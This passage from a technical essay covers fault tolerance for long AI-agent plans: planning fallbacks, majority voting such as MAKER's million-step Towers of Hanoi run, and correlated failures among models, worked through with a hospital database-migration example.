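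The plans can also become large. A 100-step run has 100 places for one failure and 4,950 pairs of places for two, and each may need a different recovery. But Domshlak proves that if each action has an intended effect and a k-fault-tolerant plan exists, then one exists in which the next action depends only on the current state, so the agent doesn't have to remember how many failures have happened. A reviewer can read such a plan as a list of states with one action for each.

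Existing software handles small cases fairly well. Domshlak translated fault-tolerant tasks into classical ones and tested them on 30 random road grids with ten spare tyres each. With one, two or four flats allowed, a standard planner found a plan or proved that none existed within ten minutes in 85 of 90 cases. A planner that worked on the untranslated tasks did so in 16.

### Planning ahead or replanning

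Many systems replan after something has gone wrong. *Resilient Motion Planning for Free-Flying Space Robots under Actuator Failures* (2026) describes this reactive approach as the standard response to failures. Replanning requires nothing extra until it is needed, but by then it may be too late. If the robot follows the three-action plan and gets a flat at x3, it can still take the spare there. If it gets the flat at x4, it is stranded. With the same 10% risk, replanning raises the robot's chance of arriving from 81% to 89%, while taking the spare along would have raised it to 97%.

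*A Model for Optimal Resilient Planning Subject to Fallible Actuators* (Baldes, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) calls a planner "panglossian" if it replans after each failure as though there will be no more. Its example is a robot with fast wheels and more reliable tracks, which has to cross a bridge with a minimum speed that the tracks can't reach. The panglossian robot uses its wheels all the way, and if they fail just before the bridge, it has to turn round and take a much longer route. A robot that plans for failure switches to its tracks on the way to the bridge to save its wheels for the crossing.

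Planning fallbacks in advance works well with replanning. Pineda, Lu and colleagues (2013), in *Fault-Tolerant Planning Under Uncertainty*, found that allowing for errors greatly increases the number of states a planner has to consider. They therefore plan for at most k faults and keep replanning during execution, which they report can give near-optimal results even when more than k faults occur.

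The tyre example shows how that is possible. Suppose the robot follows the one-fault plan and gets a flat at x3. After changing the tyre, it can fetch the second spare from x2 over the safe roads before it tries again. This raises its chance of arriving from 97.2% to 98.8%. The two-fault plan does slightly better, at 99.6%, but it takes seven actions instead of four when nothing fails.

A person may also be responsible for the step that fails. In Robohub's *programming safety into self driving cars*, Shlomo Zilberstein, who worked on the 2013 method, describes a car that asks its driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car needs a fallback, such as pulling over and stopping.

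Another way to combine the approaches is to guarantee that fallbacks exist without writing them into the plan. *Action-Failure Resilient Planning* (Aineto, Gaudenzi and colleagues, 2023) requires that from every state along the plan, the agent can still reach the goal after up to K failures. In the paper's example, a traveller at D can continue to the goal by car, by train or through another town, F, so D tolerates two failures. F has only a train, so it tolerates no failures, and neither does any plan that runs through it.

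Aineto and colleagues also assume that a failed action changes nothing and that the agent can't retry it. The ban on retries suits plans written by AI systems, because a step with flawed instructions will usually go wrong in the same way each time, whereas a trip that failed because of a flat tyre may succeed on the next attempt. The assumption that failure changes nothing is less suitable. A load that stops halfway leaves the hospital with a half-full database, and a deletion aimed at the wrong files still removes them.

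### What the extra steps cost

A planner can also build in alternatives that run whether or not anything has failed. Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do (2011), in *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models*, study tasks where the planner's description of the world may be wrong in known places. The robustness of a plan is the total probability of all the versions of the world in which it works:

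R(plan) = Σ P(version i), summed over the versions in which the plan reaches the goal

In their logistics task, robots have to load heavy containers onto trucks, and there is a 70% chance that a given manufacturer's robots cannot load them. All robots from the same manufacturer share the defect, so trying a second one doesn't help. Trying robots from j different manufacturers succeeds with probability 1 − 0.7^j, but a robot from each additional manufacturer has to travel to the containers first.

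With five makes available, raising the required robustness from 0.3 to 0.4 lengthened the plan by 38%, from 48 actions to 66. In a satellite task, raising the requirement from 0.5 to 0.6 lengthened a plan for taking images from 37 actions to 53, because the satellites had to calibrate instruments made of another material.

These jumps probably overstate how much longer a plan must be to gain robustness. The planner ignored action costs, and Nguyen and colleagues note that many of its plans were longer than necessary. The 66-action plan used all five makes, enough for a robustness of 0.83, although two would have given 0.51. When only two were available, the same rise from 0.3 to 0.4 lengthened the plan from 36 actions to 42, or by 17%.

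The robots perform these additional actions on every run, whereas a robot with a spare tyre fits it only after a flat. The advantage is that the plans don't need a signal that a step has failed, which is also true of repeating a step and voting on the result.

### Tasks without a fault-tolerant plan

Sometimes no fallback exists. In 29 of Domshlak's 30 grids, no plan could guarantee arrival after an unlimited number of flats. Limiting the number of failures makes a guarantee easier, but it may still be impossible. Aineto and colleagues took 106 tasks from planning competitions, choosing types of task where they expected some redundancy. Their program found plans for 56 of them with one failure allowed, 12 with two, and none with three or four. It proved that seven had no plan for even one failure. On many of the others, it ran out of memory or reached its half-hour time limit before finding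 an answer, so the number of solvable tasks may be considerably higher.

The program did much better on 30 tasks that Aineto and colleagues built with plenty of spare vehicles and equipment. It solved 29 of them when two failures were allowed and nine when four were allowed. As with the spacecraft, whether a fallback exists depends mostly on the available resources, and planning can't make up for the lack of a spare machine.

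If the planner can't add resources, it can aim for less. *Multi-tier Automated Planning for Adaptive Behavior (Extended Version)* (2020) proposes a hierarchy of goals, in which the agent falls back to a lesser one when the world behaves worse than expected. The agent could also wait for a set number of failures before falling back. If the hospital's migration went wrong twice, for example, the agent might stop trying to retire the old database that night and just keep the wards running on it.

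### Fallbacks need a signal

Most of these methods work only if the agent notices that a step has failed. Jensen and colleagues and Domshlak both assume that the agent can observe the full state after each action. Baldes and colleagues list as their model's first assumption that failures can be detected. Replanning also depends on detecting failures. The repair methods in *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025) start from the observed current state, and the language-model-based robot planner in *Grounding Language Models with Semantic Digital Twins for Robotic Planning* (2025) looks for alternatives if an action fails during execution.

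Behaviour trees make this dependence easy to see. Programmers of computer games and robots use them to write fallbacks by hand. Each node in the tree reports success, failure or "still running" to the node above it. A sequence node runs its children in order and fails as soon as one does. A fallback node runs its children in order until one succeeds, and fails only if they all fail. The hospital could give a fallback node two children, the first to export the listed tables and the second to copy the database files whole.

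This would help if the export crashed, provided the second method could start from the state the first had left. 1-FTP checks that condition for every failure in its model, but a behaviour tree does not. If the export locked the database files before crashing, the whole-file copy might fail too.

The missing allergy table is a harder case because the export reports success, so the fallback node never tries the second method. In Jensen and colleagues' terms, the fault counter is still zero even though the exported file is incomplete. A plan that tolerates ten faults could still lose the allergy data to this one undetected error.

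The hospital can detect the silent error by replacing the first child with a sequence that runs the export and then compares the exported file with the old database's catalogue of tables. The comparison fails because a table is missing, so the sequence fails and the fallback node moves on to the whole-file copy.

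## Repeating a step and voting on the result

The catalogue check exposes the missing allergy table because someone thought to compare tables. It would pass an export that copied every table but cut off entries after 255 characters. Voting doesn't require anyone to foresee the mistake. Suppose three agents write the hospital's export separately, and a program loads the version of each record that at least two exports share. If one export omits the allergy table or shortens an entry, the program uses the version in the other two. This triggers no alarm or fallback, and the staff may never learn that one export was flawed.

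### Two out of three

Let each attempt at a step carry a missed flaw with probability q, independently of the other attempts. The majority of three is wrong if exactly two attempts are wrong, which can happen in three ways, or if all three are:

3q²(1 − q) + q³ = 3q² − 2q³

For small q this is about 3q². At q = 0.005 it is 0.000075, or one step in 13,000 instead of one in 200. If every step goes to a vote, a 100-step plan succeeds 99.3% of the time instead of 61%, and a 1,000-step plan 93% of the time instead of 0.7%. The chance of success falls below 50% only after about 9,300 steps.

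The formula assumes that two wrong attempts always agree. If they go wrong in different ways, all three results differ, so the hospital at least learns that something is wrong. With independent attempts, 3q² is therefore an upper limit on how often a wrong result gets through unnoticed.

Voting can also replace some review. With the earlier figure of f = 5% for unreviewed steps, the majority of three unreviewed attempts is wrong 0.7% of the time. A single attempt reviewed by a person is wrong 0.5% of the time, which is only slightly better.

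| One attempt wrong | Majority of three wrong | Majority of five wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.007% | 0.0001% |
| 5% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 40% | 35% | 32% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% |

The last row shows that voting makes errors more likely when a single attempt is usually wrong. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) gives the general rule for independent votes between a right and a wrong answer. If each vote is right with probability p above one half, a majority of n votes is right with probability at least 1 − e^(−2n(p − ½)²), which approaches certainty as n grows. If p is below one half, the majority becomes almost certain to be wrong as n grows. This is a version of Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem. With more than two possible answers, the right one only has to be more common than any single wrong one. It can win with 40% of the votes if the rest split evenly between two wrong answers.

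Adding votes helps much less when the voters tend to make the same errors. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) finds that majority voting among correlated agents keeps a nonzero error rate however many agents vote.

### Recovery blocks

In the 1970s, software engineers developed two main ways of using several versions of a program, according to Powell, Arlat and colleagues in *Tolerance of Design Faults* (2011). In N-version programming, every version runs and a voter compares the results. In a recovery block, one version runs and an acceptance test checks its result. The next version runs only if that result fails, and this repeats until a result passes or no versions are left. The hospital's export is the first version in a recovery block, with the catalogue check as the acceptance test and the whole-file copy as the second version.

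A recovery block takes less work to run because the second version is rarely needed, but its reliability depends on its test. Suppose the test never rejects a right result and lets through a share a of the wrong ones. The block then delivers a wrong result with a probability of about q · a, which is 0.0005 if a is 10%. Two-out-of-three voting fails about 3q² of the time, so the block is more reliable only if a is below 3q, or 1.5% in this example. The catalogue check is well below that limit for missing tables, but it lets through all shortened entries, so a is 100% for them.

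Aksu expresses the value of a test as its effect on the odds that a result is right. If the test accepts right results with probability β and wrong ones with probability α, passing it multiplies those odds by β/α. For example, if β = 1 and α = 0.1, odds of 199 to 1 become 1,990 to 1 after a pass. A test that accepts right and wrong results equally often leaves the odds unchanged.

Powell and colleagues name correlated faults and precision problems in the voter as the main causes of failure in N-version programming. Recovery blocks fail mainly when two versions, or a version and its acceptance test, share a fault. For example, if the hospital's check compared the export with the list of tables instead of with the database's own catalogue, the incomplete export would pass.

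Railways and aircraft use mixtures of the two. At Termini station in Rome, three computer sections vote on how to control the trains, running programs that different teams wrote in different languages. A separate device shuts out any section that is outvoted. Each flight-control computer on the Airbus A320 runs two different programs. If their results diverge, the computer disconnects and another takes over. Writing more than one version is expensive, but it may not double the cost. Powell and colleagues cite a study of a real fault-tolerant system that put the extra cost at 42% to 71%, from functional specification to system test.

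### Voters can fail too

So far we have assumed that the program that counts the votes never makes a mistake. The mathematician John von Neumann dropped that assumption in his 1952 lectures, *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, which were published in 1956. He asked whether a machine could compute reliably if all its parts sometimes failed, including those that correct the others. According to *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (2025), he expected that it could, because animal brains perform long computations with noisy components.

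His basic corrective part takes three yes-or-no inputs and outputs the majority. Suppose each input is wrong with probability η, and the voter itself reverses its output with probability ε. The output is then wrong with probability

η′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

If the error rate of each input (η) and of the voter (ε) are both 0.005, the error rate of the result (η′) is 0.0051, slightly worse than using one input without a vote. The voter is a single point of failure, so the result can never be more reliable than the voter.

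Von Neumann's solution was to duplicate the voters as well, so that each round has several voters whose outputs become the inputs of the next round. A faulty voter spoils one copy of the value, and the next round can outvote that copy. But with three-way votes, setting η′ equal to η gives a stable error rate below one half only when ε is below 1/6. At ε = 0.1, the share of wrong copies settles at about 15%. At ε = 0.2, it drifts towards 50%, where the copies carry no information about the original value.

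The 1/6 threshold applies to voters that only preserve a value. Machines that also compute with the values, or use other components, may have different thresholds, and *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (2023) lists later work that tightened von Neumann's estimates. Noisy parts can imitate a perfect circuit with a modest number of extra parts if their error rate is below the threshold, but adding parts doesn't help above it.

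For plans carried out by AI agents, this matters most when results are hard to compare. An ordinary program can check whether two numbers are equal almost without error. But if three agents each write a paragraph, something has to judge whether the paragraphs agree. If that judge is another language model, its error rate ε may be as large as the error rate that the vote is meant to reduce.

### MAKER, one call per step

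*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) introduced MAKER, a system that puts every step of a long task to a vote. The paper tests MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another. The player moves one disk at a time and may never place a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

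For each move, MAKER makes a fresh call to a language model. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, and the model returns the next move and the resulting position. The prompt contains no earlier history, so old mistakes and irrelevant text can't distract the model.

MAKER in effect combines voting with a small acceptance test. It discards any answer that is too long or wrongly formatted and requests a new one, without trying to repair the old one. Meyerson and colleagues had noticed that when a model's reasoning goes wrong, its answers tend to be long and to break the required format. In their main experiment, roughly 10% of answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong, compared with about 0.1% of shorter ones. The format rule also requires every disk from 1 to 20 to appear exactly once in the new position.

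Each remaining answer counts as one vote. MAKER keeps calling the model until one answer has k more votes than any other, then passes the winning position to the next step.

To calculate how often the right answer wins, Meyerson and colleagues assume that all wrong votes go to a single rival, which is the worst case. Let p be the probability that a vote is right. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins by k, and turn every right vote into a wrong one and vice versa. The result is a sequence in which the rival wins by k, and the original is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely. These are therefore the odds that the vote ends correctly, which gives

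P(step right) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

At p = 0.995, a single answer has odds of 199 to 1 of being correct. Requiring a lead of two votes raises the odds to 199² to 1, and requiring a lead of three raises them to 199³ to 1.

| Lead k | Step wrong | Average votes per step | 1,000 steps all right | 1,048,575 steps all right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 200 | 1 | 0.7% | practically 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 39,602 | 2.02 | 97.5% | practically 0 |
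| 3 | 1 in 7,880,600 | 3.03 | 99.99% | 88% |

Requiring a lead of two votes is also safer than accepting two votes out of three, which fails three times as often at this p. After one right and one wrong vote, the third vote decides the result in two-out-of-three voting, while MAKER continues until one answer is two votes ahead.

### How the cost grows

For a plan of s steps to succeed with probability t, the lead has to be at least

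k = ln(t^(−1/s) − 1) / ln((1 − p)/p), rounded up

The lead in votes that each step needs grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, s. If each vote is correct with probability p = 0.995 and the target success rate for the whole plan is t = 90%, a plan of a thousand steps needs a lead of two votes, a million steps four, and a billion five. Each additional vote in the lead allows a plan about 199 times as long.

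A step needs about k/(2p − 1) votes on average, so the cost of the whole plan is roughly

c · s · k/(2p − 1)

where c is the cost of one call. Because k grows with ln s, the total grows with s ln s. Going from a thousand steps to a million multiplies the cost by about 2,000, of which 1,000 comes from the additional steps and only a factor of two from the additional votes. Discarding answers adds to this. If MAKER keeps a share v of them, the cost rises by a factor of 1/v.

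The number of votes needed per step rises sharply as p, the chance that a single vote is right, approaches one half. For a 90% chance of getting all of a million steps right, a model that is right 90% of the time needs a lead of eight votes, which takes about ten votes per step. A model that is right 60% of the time needs a lead of 40, which takes about 200.

This calculation depends on small steps. If each call had to produce 1,000 consecutive moves at p = 0.995, only 0.7% of calls would get every move right, so the system would need about 150 calls for each correct vote. Meyerson and colleagues show that the cost rises exponentially with the number of steps per call.

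### A million moves without an error

Meyerson and colleagues first measured several models on random samples of steps. They chose gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, because it was the cheapest way to finish the puzzle reliably. In two separate runs on 10,000 steps, it got no step wrong both times. For a 95% chance of finishing the 20-disk puzzle, the formula gave k = 3, which is enough if fewer than about 0.36% of votes are wrong.

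The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. After the first three rounds of voting, the number of undecided steps fell exponentially, so almost all the cost came from those three rounds. Accepting the first answer to get three votes would also have produced a perfect run.

Step 10,241 took 18 rounds. The right move was to place disk 2 on disk 13. In two published wrong answers, the model misread which end of a list was the top of a peg, and moved disk 13 onto a peg whose top disk was disk 2. Both answers gave the same illegal move but different resulting positions, so MAKER counted them separately. If the positions had matched, the two votes would have counted together against the right answer. A simple test for illegal moves would have rejected both answers.

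### What the puzzle leaves out

Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy in every prompt, and each step had exactly one right answer, which a program could compare with the other answers. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) describes MAKER's task as "flawless execution of a known plan". The experiment therefore provides little evidence about voting on the plan itself.

The strategy they used works for any even number of disks. With 21 disks, the same instructions would move the stack to the wrong peg, even if every agent followed them perfectly and every vote was unanimous. In the hospital, three agents who faithfully carry out an instruction to export the listed tables will all omit the allergies if the list leaves them out.

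The puzzle also suits voting because models' errors on it are largely random. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested models on a version with shuffled disk labels and found that their failures were consistent with small random errors accumulating. Voting is less suited to tasks with a few systematically difficult steps.

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tested the same kind of voting on such a task, Checkers Jumping. The player swaps two rows of n coloured pieces by sliding and jumping, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. They again supplied the strategy and made a separate call for each move. With a required lead of three votes, OpenAI's o4-mini solved the puzzle in 76% of runs at n = 11, up from 14% without voting. At n = 12, which takes only 168 moves, it succeeded in 16%.

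The model made almost no errors on most steps, but on a few it was wrong more than half the time, usually in the same way. Adding more votes on those steps only confirms the mistake. Pushkin and Abbé found that the hard steps differed considerably between models, so combining votes from different models might work better.

This is a serious objection to relying on MAKER for less regular tasks, but Pushkin and Abbé left MAKER's filter for suspicious answers out of their comparison, and they say its effect on systematic errors is unclear. The typical error on the hardest steps was to lose or add a piece when copying a long row of identical ones. MAKER's format rule for the Towers of Hanoi rejects positions with missing or duplicate disks, and a similar rule that counted pieces would presumably have caught many of these errors.

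The researchers' own remedy is to look further ahead when the votes disagree. The model then predicts eight moves at a time, from both the current and previous positions, and the system votes on what these predictions imply for the current move. This raised o4-mini's success at n = 12 from 16% to 56%, but used about 5.6 million tokens per solution instead of 1.3 million. The method also depends on some initial disagreement. For GPT-5.2 at n = 17, the initial votes were so often unanimous and wrong that the researchers had to draw 70 per step.

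Meyerson and colleagues tried a more open-ended extension, in which agents also voted on how to divide a multiplication problem into smaller ones. With enough votes, gpt-4.1-mini solved every test problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. This is some evidence that voting can help with planning, though only from a task with one right answer.

### Voting on the hospital's export

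The hospital's export suits voting fairly well because a correct copy of a record is easy to define. The simplest version uses two exports and compares them row by row. If they differ, the migration stops and a person investigates. At q = 0.005, the migration stops in about 1% of cases, and both exports are wrong in at most one in 40,000.

If the first two exports differ, a third could settle the disagreement without a person. The hospital would run it only in those cases, so it would add little work on average. But the chance of loading a wrong result would rise from q² to about 3q², because the third export might match the wrong one. If the hospital can accept the delay, stopping when the first two differ is safer.

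Voting on rows also works better than voting on whole files. Suppose three exports of a million rows each contain ten bad rows in random places. The files all differ, so no file has a majority. But the chance that some row is bad in more than one file is only about 0.03%, so a row-by-row vote almost always reconstructs a perfect copy. MAKER gets the same advantage from small steps.

The exports have to start from the same snapshot of the database, or entries made between exports will look like errors. The program that compares them also has to treat "3 May" and "03/05" as the same date, or it will report false disagreements.

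A majority isn't always the best rule. If two of three exports omit an allergy, the majority would drop it. If the hospital instead loaded every allergy that appears in any export, it would lose one only if all three omitted it, though it might also bring back entries that doctors had deleted. An unnecessary warning usually does less harm than a missing one, so the hospital might use this rule for allergies and a majority for addresses.

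### Steps that act only once

Everything in MAKER's experiment was a proposal until the vote finished. Many steps in real plans take effect as soon as someone carries them out, so repeating them before a vote can be impossible or harmful. Three agents can't each delete the same old database. If three agents each send a payment, the supplier gets paid three times, and a nurse who gives a patient three doses can't take two of them back after a vote.

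The same problem arises when agents use graphical interfaces. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) points out that each step an agent takes irreversibly changes the interface's state. A second attempt at clicking a button starts from the state left by the first, so it does not repeat the same step.

Agents can still vote on such a step before anyone takes it. Three of them could separately check whether the new database is complete, and the hospital could delete the old one only if all three agree. If each wrongly approves with probability 0.005, independently of the others, all three will wrongly approve once in eight million cases. If each also wrongly objects with probability 0.005, about 1.5% of justified deletions will be delayed, which does the hospital little harm. But one agent then has to run the command, and the vote doesn't prevent that agent from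 deleting the wrong files.

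## Why repeated steps fail together

The figure of one wrong deletion in eight million holds only if the three agents make their mistakes independently. If all three are copies of one model and read the same misleading row count, whatever fools one will probably fool the others. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause makes several supposedly separate safeguards fail together. If one in ten of an agent's wrong approvals came from a cause that fooled all three, they would all wrongly approve a deletion about once in 2,000 cases.

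### The beta factor

The simplest model of this problem divides a component's failures into two kinds. A fraction β comes from causes that also strike its duplicate, and the rest are independent. If the hospital carries out a step twice, and each attempt carries a missed flaw with probability q, both attempts are wrong with a probability of about

βq + ((1 − β)q)²

The first term covers shared failures, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. Dividing q by this sum shows how much the duplicate helps:

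gain = 1 / (β + (1 − β)²q)

The gain is always below 1/β. If β is 10%, a duplicate makes failure at most ten times less likely, however small q is. The table uses q = 0.005 and assumes that a step succeeds if either attempt is right.

| β | Both attempts wrong | Gain from the duplicate | 1,000 steps all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 40,000 | 200 times | 98% |
| 1% | 1 in 13,400 | 67 times | 93% |
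| 2% | 1 in 8,100 | 40 times | 88% |
| 10% | 1 in 1,900 | 9.6 times | 59% |
| 20% | 1 in 980 | 4.9 times | 36% |

Even the last row is far better than the 0.7% chance without duplicates. But shared failures reduce the benefit of better review. Halving q makes a double failure a quarter as likely when failures are independent, but only about half as likely once shared failures dominate.

In this model, a third copy adds almost no protection, because a shared cause makes every copy fail at once. At β = 10%, it lowers the chance that all copies are wrong by only 4%. Real equipment does somewhat better, since a shared cause often leaves some components working. According to Ma, Zhang and colleagues in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, nuclear risk models therefore mostly use more detailed methods. These methods give separate figures for two, three or more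 components failing together.

### Values measured in industry

In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) estimated β from about 12,000 maintenance records at six oil and gas installations. They worked with staff from each site to judge which dangerous failures had a common cause. Their estimates ranged from 11% for pressure safety valves to 20% for fire dampers. The values in the industry's handbook had been 5% to 7%, so earlier calculations for duplicated safety equipment may have been too optimistic.

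Estimates of β depend on the counting method. Of 54 dangerous failures in level transmitters, 13 belonged to three common-cause events, which affected nine, two and two transmitters. Dividing 13 by 54 gives a β of 24%. Counting each event as a double failure gives 13%, and a third method gives 18%. The researchers also counted failures with the same cause even when the components did not back each other up, which tends to make β too high.

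Values for American nuclear plants are much lower. In *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update*, Ma and Kvarfordt (2021) put β for a pair of components at about 1.3% for failures to act on demand, such as a pump that doesn't start, and at 2.2% for failures during operation. They give partial or uncertain common-cause events less weight, which may explain some of the difference from the oil and gas data. A third component does help, since general industry experience suggests that a shared cause disables all three in about 0.5% of failure events, compared with 2% for a pair.

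β varies widely by type of equipment. It is about 0.4% for air compressors that stop running, but 15% for the screens that filter debris from cooling water, because debris that clogs one screen tends to clog its neighbour. The general estimate for a pair fell from 4% in data from 1991 to 2005 to 2% in data from 1997 to 2015.

None of these numbers applies directly to plans written by AI systems. Two valves of the same design can fail separately because one corrodes first, but if an export script omits a table, a second run on the same database will omit it too. For a flaw in the script, β is practically 1. The hospital can lower it only by having the script written more than once, and the writers may still make the same mistake.

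### Some inputs are hard for everyone

Separately written programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee explained why in 1985. Their argument starts from the fact that inputs differ in difficulty. Let θ(x) be the probability that a newly written program fails on input x. The average of θ over all inputs is q, the overall failure rate. Two programs written separately both fail on x with probability θ(x)², so over all inputs

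P(both fail) = average of θ(x)² = q² + variance of θ

The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, the programs fail together more often than q² predicts.

Suppose that 1% of the hospital's records are awkward, perhaps with unusually long entries, and that half of all export programs mishandle any given awkward record. No program mishandles the other records. The failure rate is still 0.005, but the probability that two programs both mishandle a given record is 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.0025. This is 100 times what independence would predict, and it corresponds to a β of about one half.

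The same reasoning applies to a planner and its reviewer, as Ghanem (2026) shows in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*. The chance that a flaw gets past review is the product of their average error rates plus the covariance, which is positive if they struggle with the same steps. Ghanem proposes measuring the effect with the ratio

ρ = actual rate of missed flaws / rate expected under independence

In the earlier example of easy and hard steps, the estimate of q from the averages was 0.005, but the true figure was 0.0082, so ρ was 1.64. To estimate ρ for an AI reviewer, one can compare how often it misses flaws introduced by the planner with how often it misses flaws from an unrelated source. If it misses the planner's flaws twice as often, ρ is 2. This test seems especially important when the same model is both planner and reviewer.

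Repeated steps can also fail together less often than they would by chance. In 1989, Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the argument to programs written by different methods, each with its own difficult inputs. If the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the pair does better than two independent programs would. For example, one hospital export might have trouble with long entries, and another with entries that contain foreign characters. If no record has both long entries and foreign characters, the two exports never fail on the same record.

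### Knight and Leveson's experiment, repeated with agents

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The result was controversial. Powell and colleagues note that a later reanalysis still found voting among the versions to be substantially more reliable than a single program.

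Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems. They gave the original specification to five coding agents running 23 models, and asked each combination of agent and model for one version in each of Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed 200 preliminary tests. They then ran these programs on a million new inputs, and counted a result as a failure if any of its 241 output bits differed from a reference program's.

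Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. This comparison understates the problem because one very poor program failed 10,469 times and would often have failed alongside others by chance. Among the Pascal programs alone, there were 419 coincident failures, compared with about three expected.

Voting still helped. The researchers formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and took the majority result in each. A single program failed 387 times on average, and a group failed 131 times. The majority was never wrong in 11,844 groups, or 68%, while 56% of single programs never failed.

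The published counts are exactly consistent with 18 programs failing on the same 419 inputs and two others sharing ten failures. If that is what happened, the 419 shared inputs account for 157 of the average program's 387 failures, and voting reduced these only to 131. It removed nearly all of the other 230, most of which came from the one very poor program. If all failures had been independent, the average group would have failed only about 0.3 times. Voting divided the overall failure rate by three, which corresponds to a β of about one third in the beta-factor model.

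The main shared mistake was in geometry. Two of the 15 launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. If the points lie almost in a line, the first circle can be far larger than the second. Ron and colleagues report that the mistakes shared by the human-written programs from the 1980s were also mainly in geometric calculations.

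### Voting on 224 programming problems

We can't tell from one specification how typical these results are. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming-contest problems, using five languages and three prompt styles, in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests and simulated votes among the rest. A vote counted as a success only if the majority passed every test for the problem.

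To separate the effect of voting from the quality of the programs, they measured

effectiveness = actual gain in reliability / gain expected under independence

The result was 0.43 with three programs and 0.44 with five, so the two extra votes added very little of the available gain. Average reliability was 0.88 with one program, 0.90 with three and 0.91 with five.

Failures overlapped most on difficult inputs. On ordinary tests, 66% of pairs of programs failed together significantly more often than chance would predict, compared with 72% on edge cases such as the largest permitted input. This fits Eckhardt and Lee's explanation. It also means that adding votes is less effective in unusual cases, which is a problem for anyone who adds them mainly to protect against those cases.

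Nogueira and colleagues also examined about 650 faulty programs by hand. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same mistake. They judged how values on a grid were connected from totals such as the grid's size instead of from the actual layout. Programs can therefore share a misunderstanding even when their failures on a particular set of tests differ.

The gains in the two studies are hard to compare because Ron and colleagues counted wrong results from programs that had already passed 200 tests, while Nogueira and colleagues chose problems of moderate difficulty for the models and required the majority to pass every test. But the pattern is similar. Voting removes mistakes that few of the programs make, so it protects well against one unusually poor program. It does little about a mistake that a third or half of them make, and nothing about one that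 they all make.

### Different models

The best-supported remedy is to use different models. In Nogueira and colleagues' study, groups of three programs from the same model achieved 27% of the gain expected if the programs failed independently, compared with 44% for groups that used at least two models. With five programs, the figures were 24% and 44%. All twelve models benefited more from being combined with other models than with further copies of themselves.

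Other kinds of variety helped less. Mixing programming languages raised effectiveness from 0.37 to 0.44 with three programs. Mixing prompts raised it only from 0.41 to 0.44, even though one prompt explicitly asked for unconventional solutions, so varying the prompts is a poor substitute for using different models.

The choice of models also matters. The best combination, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, had an effectiveness of 0.59 with three programs and 0.69 with five. One pair of weaker models did worse with five votes than a single program would have done on average.

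Even different models learn from overlapping collections of public text and code, and some are descended from the same earlier model. Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine models, which found broadly the same coding errors in every model's programs. In Ron and colleagues' experiment, 55% of pairs of failing programs from different agents failed on exactly the same inputs, not much less than the 65% for pairs from the same agent.

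It is unclear whether progress in AI will make this better or worse. Ghanem cites a study by Goel and colleagues that found that models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable. Nogueira and colleagues found that the failures of their stronger models overlapped less with those of other models, possibly because the stronger models avoided the simple errors that weaker ones share. However, they did not test the largest models available, and contest problems may not resemble the steps of a long plan.

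A stronger objection to mixing models is that the additional voters may be worse. No combination in Nogueira and colleagues' study beat GPT-OSS alone, which had a reliability of 0.98. In Ron and colleagues' experiment, none of the accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex agent failed. If a planner that is wrong 0.5% of the time votes with two weaker models that are each wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong about 1.1% of the time, even if their errors are independent. When the most capable model available writes the plan, the other voters may well be this much weaker.

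But the hospital needs tests with known answers to find out which model is best, and it may not have them for its migration. In that case, voting limits the damage from a bad choice. In Ron and colleagues' experiment, the worst single program failed 10,469 times, while the worst group of three failed 419 times.

### A different method or source of data

The hospital can also change how a step is done instead of who does it. The whole-file copy, for example, needs no list of tables. For allergies, the pharmacy's own records could serve as a second source, which would help even if the old database had lost an entry. Littlewood and Miller's argument gives reason to expect that changing the method would help more than another version of the same export, but there is less direct evidence for it.

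Powell and colleagues describe a robot-planning experiment in which a simulated planetary rover had to take photographs, communicate with an orbiter and return to its starting point. One version planned with a single model of its world, which represented positions as coordinates. The other could switch to a second model, which used named places and a different way of planning movements. When the first model contained deliberate faults, the second version had 41% fewer failed missions in the three simpler environments and 29% fewer across all four environments, including the hardest.

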